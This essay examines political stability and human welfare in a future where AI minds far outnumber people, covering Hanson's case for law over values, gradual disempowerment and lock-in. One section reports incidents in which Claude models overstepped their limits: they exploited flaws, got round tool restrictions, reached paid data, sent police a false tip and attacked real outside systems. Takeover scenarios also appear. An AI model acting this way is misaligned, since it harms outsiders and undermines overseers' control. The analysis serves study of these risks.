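# Political stability and human welfare when humans are a small minority

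## How humans could become a small minority, and what stability means

Political stability and human welfare under a human minority is a problem in AI governance and political philosophy. It concerns a community with a single system of government, where AI systems do nearly all the work and far outnumber the people. Such a community could be perfectly orderly while its human residents were poor, or comfortable but without any say in its government. Writers who agree about the technology disagree about how likely each outcome is and how much it would matter.

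Philosophers call these AI systems digital minds, meaning software, either an advanced AI or an emulation of a brain, that may have interests or moral status of its own. The political problem exists whether or not they have either, because an AI with no inner life can still earn money, fly an armed drone and, where the law allows it, vote.

### Why digital minds could outnumber people

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) makes the basic argument. Software can be copied exactly and almost instantly, and a copy of a trained mind does not need to grow up or go to school. Firms can keep building computers as long as the minds running on them earn more than the hardware costs. A population that begins with a few expensive systems could therefore grow exponentially, expanding as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in several centuries.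 Growth slows only when some other input runs short. Before then, wages could fall to the cost of running one more machine, which may be less than a person needs to live on.

Digital minds may also take fewer resources to sustain than humans, since they need no food, housing or medicine. In a hypothetical example from Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that would support one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to one. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more welfare than a human from the same resources.

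Greater speed lets each digital mind do more thinking in the same time. Processors cycle millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom consider it likely that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, a digital mind would do a thousand years of human thinking in one year. Running a mind faster takes more hardware, so the same machines can run a few fast minds or many slow ones. A headcount alone can therefore overstate or understate how much thinking digital minds do.

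Even if hardware would permit so many digital minds, people may not want to build them. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin point out in *Digital Minds* that the designs that produce conscious experience may have little or no commercial value. But they add that some influential AI researchers are already pursuing designs with features that theorists associate with consciousness.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2025) tries to count digital minds. He uses observable traits rather than consciousness: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. A system need not have all five. Each trait is scored from 1 to 3, and a system's "mindedness" is the square of its total score, divided by 225, so the maximum total of 15 gives 1. A virtual friend scores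 0.87 and a virtual employee 0.36.

Shiller then estimates demand and supply separately. For demand, he lists possible uses for such systems, such as virtual friends and assistants, robot labourers, and inhabitants of simulated worlds. He guesses at the customers and adoption rate for each use, then adds up the results.

| Year | Median | Mean | 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
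| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

Roughly eight billion people are alive today. On the median figures, humans are still the large majority in 2050. On the mean figures they are a minority, but not a small one, and they fall to about a tenth of the total only near the top of the range. Much of the gap between the median and mean totals comes from virtual employees. Shiller's median for them in 2050 is zero and his mean is 1.26 billion, because he gives substantial weight to a future in which firms automate office work with specialised tools that have no lasting goals or personality. The totals are rough because medians do not strictly add up across categories, and the last column assumes that every category reaches its limit at once.

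The supply side is a single division:

number of minds = (world computing capacity × share given to digital minds) ÷ computing needed per mind

In Shiller's moderate scenario for 2050, the world's AI chips can perform about 3.25 × 10²⁵ operations a second. If 0.01% of that capacity went to digital minds and each needed 1.4 × 10¹² operations a second, it could support 2.3 billion of them. Shiller derives that requirement from Llama-2 7B, a small language model. If each mind instead needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, an estimate for a whole human brain, the same capacity would support about 3 million. Nobody knows which benchmark is right, and the choice changes the result by a factor of about 700.

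Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to be the main limit on the number of digital minds, which will depend mostly on what people want. But his demand model covers only minds that people build to serve human needs, and leaves out autonomous AIs that reproduce. He grants that this could lead to very large numbers, and it is close to the process Shulman and Bostrom had in mind. His table is therefore of little use for forecasting a world where AIs are no longer built mainly for human customers.

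### Headcount, votes, wealth and force

A group's political power depends on how many members it has, how many votes they cast, what share of wealth and income they hold, and how many soldiers, police and weapons they command. A large group can therefore still have no power. With AI, a group could be dominant by one of these measures and negligible by the others.

In August 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had more than 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at the same time, as Syzov (2026) reported in Ukrainian in *Anthropic Says Claude Leads 26% of Its Research and Development*. These agents have no votes or property. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imagined AI called Emma, whose mental make-up resembles that of an ordinary human adult. Emma also cannot vote, own property or freely enter a contract, and its well-being gets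 attention only when that is advantageous.

Voting power can be separated from wealth too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing to sell shares to the public that the founders will largely run it indefinitely through a special class of share, however much money outsiders invest. Anthropic is a company, but a state's constitution could in principle do the same for a minority of citizens.

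However numerous digital minds become, they can outvote humans only if the law lets them vote, and lawmakers have good reason to hesitate. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Public opinion may also delay voting rights for a while. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts what share of citizens would come to favour civil rights for digital minds beyond basic protection from harm, and the median answer was 30%.

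*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a military scenario in which governments replace soldiers with drones, then hand over almost all control as AI becomes far better than human operators at directing huge fleets. The drones have no votes or money. Human leaders still hold office and negotiate, but they have programmed their red lines into the drones, which escalate faster than the leaders can call them off.

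In another of their scenarios, all four kinds of weight shift, one after another, though nobody intends to kill anyone. Humanoid robots become common assistants from 2027. They are good company, and many argue fervently for their own sentience because people have trained or asked them to. Eventually some jurisdictions give certain robots the same legal rights as humans. AIs enter politics as advisers to human politicians who all but promise to rubber-stamp their advice. The economy improves, and some countries let AIs stand for office themselves. In 2030 unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, pledging to give their earnings to charity and small dividends to their creators. They soon become the main producers and consumers. A tiny fraction of humans still matter economically, as rentiers who live on income from robots they own, where the law permits it, rather than from work.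 Humans are also a minority of voters, with little power even as a bloc. Then solar panels become a more profitable use of farmland than crops, and food runs short. Protesters have nothing to bargain with, the few who turn to violence lose, and most of the rest starve within a few years.

Critch and Tsimerman wrote this story for people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they present it as a possibility to avoid, not a prediction. A story like this can show that its steps fit together, and most of them do, but two look weak. First, the countries give the vote to beings that factories can produce by the million, apparently without any of the precautions that Bostrom and Shulman think are unavoidable. Second, it is odd that robots pledged to charity would let the humans go hungry.

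### How near the premise is

AI research at Anthropic has already shifted a long way from humans to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tracks, among other things, how much AI research is done by AI. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Syzov notes that the figure was practically zero at the start of the year. Claude now also collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. These figures cover one occupation at one firm, but that occupation produces the next generation of AI.

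For work in general there are only forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May about an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If it comes, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, said 2047.

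Those dates may be too late. The same panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. The forecast dates are also for AI that beats the best professionals in every field, and AI could take over most office work well before then. But neither the forecast nor the Anthropic figure covers physical work, and the robot scenario requires a great deal of it.

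### What people mean by stability

Political stability ordinarily means that a political order persists without violent breakdown. Writers on AI often use the term to mean only part of this, or something more.

Some writers use "stability" to mean the absence of violence. Bostrom and Shulman argue that humans will need far more of this kind of stability than they have ever had, because events in a digital society would happen faster. Suppose a society has a war, a revolution or a wave of expropriation (the taking of property without consent or fair payment) once a century in its own time. If a digital society runs a thousand times faster than ours, it would have one about every five weeks, and a person would have to survive 800 of them to reach eighty. The thousandfold speed is an assumption, but even a much lower speed would give an alarming number.

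Others use "stability" to mean that institutions such as courts, offices and election rules persist. The extreme case is lock-in, where nobody can change the institutions or values. Institutions can persist almost regardless of what happens to the people living under them. In the robot scenario, the stock market keeps operating, but its indices no longer track human prosperity.

Economists tend to think of stability as equilibrium, a situation in which no party gains by changing its conduct alone. This explains why an order lasts, but a lasting order can still be unpleasant, as when an arms race is an equilibrium. The call for a May 2026 meeting, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, includes this worry as a question, "Are there equilibria which preserve non-competitive human values?" There may be several equilibria, and which one the parties reach can depend on a focal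 point, an option that each chooses, without any agreement, because it expects the others to choose it.

Finally, an order may last because its members accept it as just, which the philosopher John Rawls called stability for the right reasons. This kind of stability depends on who counts as a member. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that, on Rawls's account, a person needs only a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and that an AI could in principle have both without feeling anything. They do not think present systems qualify. If later systems do, nearly all the members of an order could sincerely accept it as just even if the humans among them objected.

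### Survival, welfare and control

None of these senses of stability covers how humans fare, which includes their survival, welfare and control. Welfare is how well their lives go. Control is their ability to shape, contest and reverse the decisions that govern them, and disempowerment is the loss of that control.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, which they think possible "despite continued biological survival and material prosperity". It can happen without an initial disaster, through gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, politics and culture. They add that delegating decisions to AI is not in itself disempowerment, because people may keep the right to overrule or replace the AI. Welfare can also fail while people remain in control, as when voters with full power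 over a poor country choose badly.

Some argue that governance should aim for a stable legal order that protects the persons and property of both humans and AIs, because humans can live well under such an order without running it. Others reply that the order could last indefinitely while humans fared badly, since states have mostly looked after people whose labour, taxes or military service they needed. A third view is that any outcome that leaves out human interests is unacceptable, no matter how stable it is or how well its other inhabitants live.

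## The view that stable law is the right goal

The case for putting order first is much older than AI. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described how people would live with no power strong enough to stop them attacking one another. Anyone who planted a field would have to expect others to band together and take the crop, and perhaps his life. People would have little reason to plant, so there would be no farming, trade, building, arts or letters, and life would be "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

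Hobbes compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days and not just a shower or two. Even when nobody is fighting, people stop building things once they know that their neighbours are willing to fight. Some who would have been happy with what they had will also attack first, because they cannot be sure of the others. Hobbes calls this motive diffidence, meaning distrust. It could start a war between humans and AIs, or between two groups of AIs, without any malice on either side. Hobbes's first law of nature is therefore "to seek peace and follow it", and his second is that each person should give up the freedom to do as he likes to others, provided they do the same.

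Hobbes values peace for what it does for the people living under it. He thinks nobody can sign away the right to resist someone trying to kill them, because people give up their other rights to stay alive. He would not have defended an order that kept the peace by starving some of its members. His argument also assumes that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. Humans might pose no such threat to far more capable AIs, which would then need some other reason to keep the peace with them.

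The political scientist Samuel Huntington set a similar priority after studying new states. He opened *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) by writing that the most important distinction among countries "concerns not their form of government but their degree of government" (quoted in Kaplan 2013). By that test the United States and the Soviet Union were much alike, because both could raise taxes, conscript soldiers and carry out a policy, while many newly independent countries could not.

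Fukuyama (2011) explains in *Samuel Huntington's Legacy* that Huntington was attacking the belief that growth, education and good government arrive together. Economic change brings new groups into politics. If these groups arrive faster than institutions can make room for them, they become frustrated, and coups and civil wars follow. Huntington concluded that a state should establish order before it widens participation. Some of his readers went further and recommended an "authoritarian transition", in which a dictator builds a working state and legal system before the country becomes democratic.

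Digital minds could be the fastest-arriving new group in history. Huntington's argument would suggest that courts and property law should be ready for them well before anyone discusses giving them the vote. His evidence comes mostly from the disorder of the 1950s and 1960s. It is good evidence that disorder is bad for nearly everyone, but weaker evidence that order is good for people who have no say in it. Fukuyama, who admires Huntington's book, thinks democracy has spread because it holds rulers to account effectively, which order alone does not do.

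### Hanson's argument for law over values

The economist Robin Hanson applies the same priority to AI in *Prefer Law To Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would like, most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones that would stay beneath humans in status. Experts at a workshop were happier with powerful robots, but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thinks law matters most, and that both groups missed this.

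He asks the reader to imagine having to leave home and choose another country. Most people would want friends nearby, cheap goods, demand for their skills, and little danger of being robbed or killed. Hardly anyone would look for a country whose people were short and sickly, or choose one by how its people answered a survey of values.

Then he asks instead where one would retire. Demand for one's skills now matters much less, but prices and safety matter as much as ever. A retiree lives on savings, so she depends on a bank to pay her interest, a tenant to pay the rent and many strangers not to break into her house. She doesn't need any of them to share her religion or politics, and their honesty matters more to her than whether they have similar tastes or opinions.

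The two choices correspond to two periods. While robots are about as capable as people, Hanson says, humans should want them to be as capable as possible, because the robots will be their trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will have little to sell and, like the retiree, will mainly need the robots to respect their property. If the robots keep peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects humans to have a "comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world. He recommends law because he expects people to prosper under it.

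Hanson does allow that values matter a little. Newcomers who share our tastes may crowd our hiking trails, and very unhappy ones may revolt. In a democracy, a large number of newcomers could vote to overturn the law under which everyone else prospers. He treats these concerns as secondary, which seems fair for most human immigration but not for voters who can be mass-produced.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that humans could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a powerful AI that was merely neutral about their existence. Hanson sees in this warning the same fears that people have about foreigners, including the fear of strangers. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, but contracts, courts and treaties now work between people who have little in common. The two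 sides can want quite different things, as long as each knows what behaviour to expect from the other in equilibrium and their languages can be translated.

Hanson takes the fear of war and theft more seriously. Both have declined a great deal over the last few centuries, which he attributes mostly to better ways of making commitments and monitoring important actions, and only a little to empathy for distant people. This explanation of human history may not apply to parties with very unequal power. Hanson met the same doubt when he described his retirement analogy to about 70 retirees. In *Retiring Humans*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he reports that many of them thought only empathy stops younger people from killing them and taking their savings. He thinks there are economic reasons too. A commenter on the post replied that robots could easily coordinate against humans because the line between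 the two groups is so clear.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that humans and AIs live intermingled, so that many alliances include members of both. He also recommends that they settle disputes in the same institutions, which should treat them as similarly as possible. This advice is partly meant to blur the distinction between humans and AIs. It is hard to reconcile with any plan to give humans special legal protection, because every special rule reinforces that distinction.

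### Growing richer with a shrinking share

Hanson's retirees can do well even if they own less and less of the world. Suppose humans start with 10% of all wealth. The economy and its total wealth grow 20% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows today. Humans earn the same 20% on what they own but spend a tenth of it, so their wealth grows 18% a year. After *t* years:

human share = 10% × (1.18 ÷ 1.20)^*t*

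| Years | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × | 10% |
| 25 | 63 × | 6.6% |
| 50 | 3,900 × | 4.3% |
| 100 | 15 million × | 1.9% |

Humans' share of wealth halves about every 41 years and approaches zero, but humans still become much richer. Someone who starts with $100,000 has about $390 million after fifty years. If she mostly wants things that a growing economy makes cheaper or more plentiful, she has little reason to mind that AIs own 95.7% of everything.

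All of this depends on her keeping what she owns. If a war or a change of regime had a 1% chance each year of wiping out her savings, she would have about a 60% chance of still holding them after fifty years. At 5% a year, that chance falls to about 8%. A slightly higher return matters little compared with that risk, which is why this view puts order first.

The example also assumes that people can live on a tenth of their return, and most could not. At a 20% return, a tenth of the return on $100,000 is $2,000 a year. Even someone who spends the whole return needs savings of five years' spending to live on it forever. If she has $100,000 and spends $20,000 a year, her savings stay at $100,000. If she spends $25,000, she runs out in the ninth year, despite the boom. Hanson says that "modest savings today" and secure property rights could keep many descendants alive, but a great many people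 have saved far less than five years' spending.

People who own nothing gain nothing under this calculation, however fast the economy grows. Even with an average human share of 10%, a few people could own nearly all of it. Hanson mentions what happened to horses when cars arrived. They had only their labour to offer, and most could no longer earn their keep. A person without savings or wages would be in much the same position unless somebody gave her an income, and property law alone does not require anyone to do so.

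The other weak point is anything in fixed supply. Suppose the price of land rises 20% a year, as fast as total wealth. After fifty years humans have 3,900 times as much money, but land costs 9,100 times as much, so they can buy only 43% as much land as before. Hanson's example is property with a sea view, which the descendants of richer people might buy up. He points out that the problem shrinks if the rich want something else, which gives humans a reason to prefer AIs whose tastes differ from their own.

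That works for sea views but much less well for energy, or for farmland that could hold solar panels, as in Critch and Tsimerman's robot story, because AIs need electricity whatever their tastes. People who already own farmland or power stations would gain from rising prices. People who hold only money, or shares in firms that do not keep up, could be nominally rich and still unable to afford food.

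### Why not give AIs our values?

Someone who accepts all this might still think Hanson is aiming too low. Trade gives people only what they can pay for. AIs that wanted humans to flourish would feed the woman with no savings as well as the one with $390 million, and would keep looking for ways to help them both. If developers could reliably build such AIs, humans would benefit far more than they could by trading.

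To share human values in the sense that matters here, the AIs would have to want good things for humans. Copying human desires into them would not be enough, because the same desire can make people rivals, as when two people each want the best seat in a theatre.

Supporters of this view reply that law demands much less from AI designers. An AI that acts on human values must have all the important ones right, including those its designers forgot to mention, whereas a law-abiding AI can have almost any goals as long as it stays within certain limits. Outsiders can also check whether an AI obeys the law more easily than whether its values are good. An inspector can find out whether a factory has dumped waste into a river, but would find it hard to establish whether its managers care about the river. The difference is greater when an AI is much cleverer than its inspectors, because they could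 not tell whether a surprising decision came from good values or bad ones. Nearly everyone would be in the inspectors' position and would have to trust the company that built the AI.

This reply assumes that no single AI quickly becomes stronger than everyone else put together. If one did, nobody could enforce a law against it, and its values would matter more than anything else. The case for law is stronger if AIs improve step by step and power stays spread out.

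Hanson's titles make the contrast between law and values sound a little cleaner than it is. An AI can obey the law to avoid punishment or because it is disposed to obey. Deterrence works only while somebody can catch and punish the AI. The less able humans are to do that, the more they have to rely on the AI's disposition. A settled disposition to obey the law is itself a value that developers have to instil, though a narrower one than caring about everything humans care about.

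### How law-abiding AI systems are now

*Law-Following AI* (2025), an article for the Fordham Law Review, proposes building that disposition in. Lawmakers would place legal duties directly on AI agents, with or without giving them rights, and in high-stakes settings would require developers to design agents that refuse illegal instructions. Earlier proposals mostly involved translating a few rules into code. Because current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, the article proposes holding agents to a body of law about as broad as the one that binds people.

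The alternative is what the article calls an AI henchman, an agent that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever that serves the user's interests. A good henchman usually obeys the law, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. According to the article, demand for henchmen is likely to be strong, since a user loses something every time an agent refuses to break a rule. In one of the article's imagined cases, set in 2032, a president facing defeat secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent, and they hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A legal order can fail even if its laws stay on the books when the agents who carry out its commands will do anything they are told.

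The proposal does not cover every law, and it lets agents take some legal risks. It makes its case most confidently for agents that exercise government power and is tentative about other settings. That is a large gap for Hanson's purposes, because his retirees would hold most of their property in private markets.

The article also concedes that it is unclear how well deployed AI systems follow the law. Some evidence has since appeared in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), which describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around limits on its web tool, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. The company says the cases it has found had minimal effects in the real world. But people who live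 on income from property have to fear AI systems taking what they own without paying, and reaching data without paying for it is a small example of that.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out tasks it had made up for itself on random web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Whether the tip counted as "destructive" is arguable, but the police could charge a person who knowingly did the same. The short list of prohibitions left out something that an ordinary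 criminal code covers, which is a point in favour of making the whole law the standard.

Other cases were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The models were doing hacking exercises, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. This partly excuses them, but Anthropic found that when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. The company also notes that the models kept to their assigned exercises and never tried to hide what they had done.

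Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. The testers had asked for an attack on a simulated network and had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. The 21% rate therefore applies to hacking tests without safeguards, not to office work.

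The rates in broader monitoring are far lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier version of Mythos, reports that the model circumvented a restriction in under 0.01% of completions (single outputs). Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no incidents as bad as the original four. But a very low rate can still mean many violations when there are many agents. At 0.01%, a billion completions a day would include 100,000 circumvented restrictions, most of them presumably trivial.

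Human societies also live with a lot of lawbreaking, and cope by catching enough of it. The Philadelphia police marked the false tip as spam, so it did not harm the investigation. But they criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The delay occurred while one company was checking its own model in its own tests. Courts that protected human property among billions of faster agents would have to notice violations much sooner.

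## The view that a stable order can leave humans badly off

Hanson's retirees are safe as long as the courts enforce their claims, but critics of that plan ask why the courts would keep doing so. These critics think that economies and governments have served people largely because they could not run without them. AI could end that dependence without disturbing the political order, so the order could last a very long time and still stop serving humans.

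*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. It describes humans losing influence through a great many separate decisions to use an AI instead of a person, with no sudden takeover. This could happen even if every AI were obedient and law-abiding and none of them plotted together.

### Why institutions have served people

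On this account, people keep large institutions serving their interests in two ways. They do so openly when they vote or choose what to buy, and without trying because every institution relies on human work and thought. A government that lets its people starve, for example, soon has fewer taxpayers and soldiers. It is hard to know how much this reliance helps people, since no society has ever been without it.

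In the economy, people can lose influence through falling wages. A supermarket stocks what shoppers want because shoppers have money, and most of them have money because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the same work for less, firms that keep their human staff lose business to firms that don't. Wages fall, and so does the share of all spending that comes from people. Producers then shift to making what other buyers want, perhaps chips and power stations.

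States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's co-authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that this is why Western states have treated their citizens well for the past 200 or 300 years. Freedom and private property were also the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. A state funded by taxes on AI firms and policed by AI has less reason to listen to its citizens. This claim can be partly tested against the record of oil-rich states. Duvenaud expects many citizens to become something like full-time activists, because people whose whole income is a state payment can increase it only by persuading the state to pay more.

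Culture depends on people too. Ideas need living believers to pass them on, which puts harmful ideas at a disadvantage. The Shakers, for example, an American sect that forbids sex, have nearly died out. But if AIs write most of the books, films and posts, an idea could spread without doing its human believers any good. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson rejects much of the argument but accepts this part. He adds that people would still be the paying audience, and would be unlikely to pay for an ideology aimed at killing them.

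The historical claim is too strong if it means that people live well when others need them. Plantation owners in the Americas depended entirely on slaves and treated them abominably. Mowshowitz claims more modestly, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that even dictators have had to keep people alive and able to work and fight. Need limits how badly rulers can treat a population, but the limit can still allow terrible treatment, and it can fail when replacements are cheap. On many Caribbean sugar estates, whose owners could keep buying new slaves, deaths outnumbered births for generations.

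### How the losses reinforce one another

Each of the three systems could in principle help when another fails. If wages collapse, for example, voters can demand that the state tax AI firms and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues think this help would be weaker than it looks, because economic, political and cultural power feed into one another. A firm that makes more money by replacing its staff with AI can spend some of it on lobbying for rules that make replacement easier, and some on persuading the public to welcome the change. It can then replace more people and has more to spend, while the people who might object have lost their wages.

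A feedback loop can run in either direction, though. Davidson asks why three systems that serve people fairly well today wouldn't help one another stay that way, since rich voters could keep governments responsive and those governments could keep voters rich. In the discussion that begins with Kulveit's comment *Also very rough response*, another co-author answers that the loop can easily go the opposite way. That is true, but it doesn't settle which way the loop will go. Cheap machine labour works against people at the start, and neither side has measured how large that effect is compared with the effect of governments' responses.

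Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees to which citizens could lose power to the state. In relative disempowerment, citizens lose power compared with the state but may live very comfortably. Public services could be excellent and elections could continue, even though citizens no longer understood or steered what the government did. In absolute disempowerment, citizens lose the means to look after themselves and cannot stop the state from harming or neglecting them.

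The retiree with $390 million and a shrinking share of the world's wealth has suffered only a relative loss, and she may not mind. But she has nothing to bargain with if the state later turns on her, so her present comfort gives her little protection against terrible treatment later.

Neither loss has to be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only when people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. An order that treated humans badly for fifty years and then gave way to a better one would be a more familiar kind of disaster.

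### What used to bring bad governments down

In the past, people under a bad government could hope to outlast it. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) ask whether they could still do so after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI could remove each of four causes of past upheavals.

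Foreign intervention is the most obvious threat to a regime's stability. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and the Spanish and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime by living better. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were plainly richer and happier. A world government, or a power with similar reach, would face neither foreign armies nor comparison with better-off foreigners.

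Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors have different ideas. Medicine might end ageing, and AI officials would not age. Ageing may limit rulers' time in power less than it seems, however. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Caplan, by contrast, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

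New technology can change what people value. Farming probably made societies more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop once there were no major technologies left to invent. They could stop sooner if one group became so dominant that no invention would let a weaker group overtake it.

That leaves rebellion from within. Many coups and revolutions succeed because soldiers and police join in or stand aside. AI forces that shared the regime's goals would do neither, and without help from inside those forces, rebels would be hopelessly outmatched.

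The AIs might change their minds over thousands of years, so Finnveden and colleagues also consider how an institution could keep them faithful to its founding goals. It could store those goals in an AI that understood them in detail, then start up a fresh copy whenever a hard case arose. It could also reset its working AIs often, have them check one another, and settle disagreements by majority vote. An institution would need only a few copies of its records to keep them safe. If each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a year, independently of the others, the chance that most of the copies go wrong is about one in 100,000 with five copies and one in 80 million with nine. An institution that repaired the damaged copies every year could preserve its goals more or less indefinitely.

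Voting among copies of an AI does not protect an institution's goals if the same argument changes every copy's mind. A cautious institution could keep its AIs away from such arguments, and in the extreme case halt progress in philosophy. It could preserve nearly any goal this way, including democracy, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for one religion, or the wishes of a small group of people.

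All this depends on two large assumptions: that people have learned to build AIs that reliably pursue a chosen goal, and that one institution already dominates the world's economy and armed forces. If both hold, Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that an order could last for millions of years on Earth. They think it more likely than not that one could last for a trillion years, unless it met an alien civilisation.

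The second assumption is hard to reconcile with the first argument. Kulveit and colleagues describe firms and states that give up human influence because they are competing, whereas Finnveden and colleagues describe a power with no competitors left. The first situation could lead to the second if the winner of the competition made its position permanent. But the two cannot exist at the same time, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.

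People might build such an order for ordinary reasons, such as surviving the faster wars and upheavals that Bostrom and Shulman warn of. Finnveden and colleagues add that once a society had achieved that much stability, making it last many times longer might take little more effort. Hanson's retirees, who want order above almost everything, would be likely to support it. The same methods could also protect a bill of rights, or an order that only a democratic vote could change, so how well humans fare depends heavily on what people choose to make permanent.

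If AI removed the old causes of change, a government's survival would no longer be a sign that it treated people well. Suppose half of all governments treat their people well, and 60% of these survive for a century, compared with 20% of the others. Three-quarters of the survivors then treat people well, so survival is a fairly good sign. Now suppose AI raises both survival rates to 95%. Half of the survivors then treat people well, the same proportion as at the start, so an observer learns nothing from a government's survival. The figures are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever good and bad governments are equally likely to survive.

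### The English enclosures

The English enclosures are a real case of an orderly state taking resources from people who could not stop it. They turned open fields and common land into private farms, and Parliament authorised thousands of them, mostly between about 1760 and 1830. One participant brought them up in an online debate about whether AIs would respect human property. He said that the elite had deliberately impoverished most of the country, that the government killed those who resisted, and that the economy "ticked along fine" even though most of the villagers remained poor, landless labourers until they died.

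His opponent replied that England went on to lead the industrial revolution, which brought large and lasting gains to every social class. He thought enclosure had probably helped a good deal by making farms more productive. He granted that inequality rose and that many people were worse off, especially at first.

Economic historians give some support to each of these claims. Poor families had grazed a cow or gathered fuel on the commons, and many who did so by custom, without a legal title, received nothing when the land was enclosed. Historians still dispute how many families relied on the commons. The talk of killing fits earlier uprisings, such as Kett's Rebellion of 1549, better than the period of parliamentary enclosure, when deaths were rare. Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found that parliamentary enclosure raised crop yields and made landownership more unequal.

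The later gains reached workers slowly. The economic historian Robert Allen calculates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. After that, wages grew faster than output. Somebody who lost access to a common in 1780 would probably have died before the recovery. It is also hard to say how much enclosure contributed to the recovery, since industry was growing for other reasons.

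The enclosures are a difficult case for anyone who relies on law alone, because they were legal and Parliament and the courts worked as usual throughout. Workers eventually recovered in large part because factory owners needed their labour, so unions could bargain by withholding it. If AI did the work, dispossessed people could not recover this way. The first participant also saw a problem with counting winners and losers. A change that benefited a trillion AIs and a handful of humans would have far more winners than losers, even if nearly everyone alive today lost.

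### How likely it is

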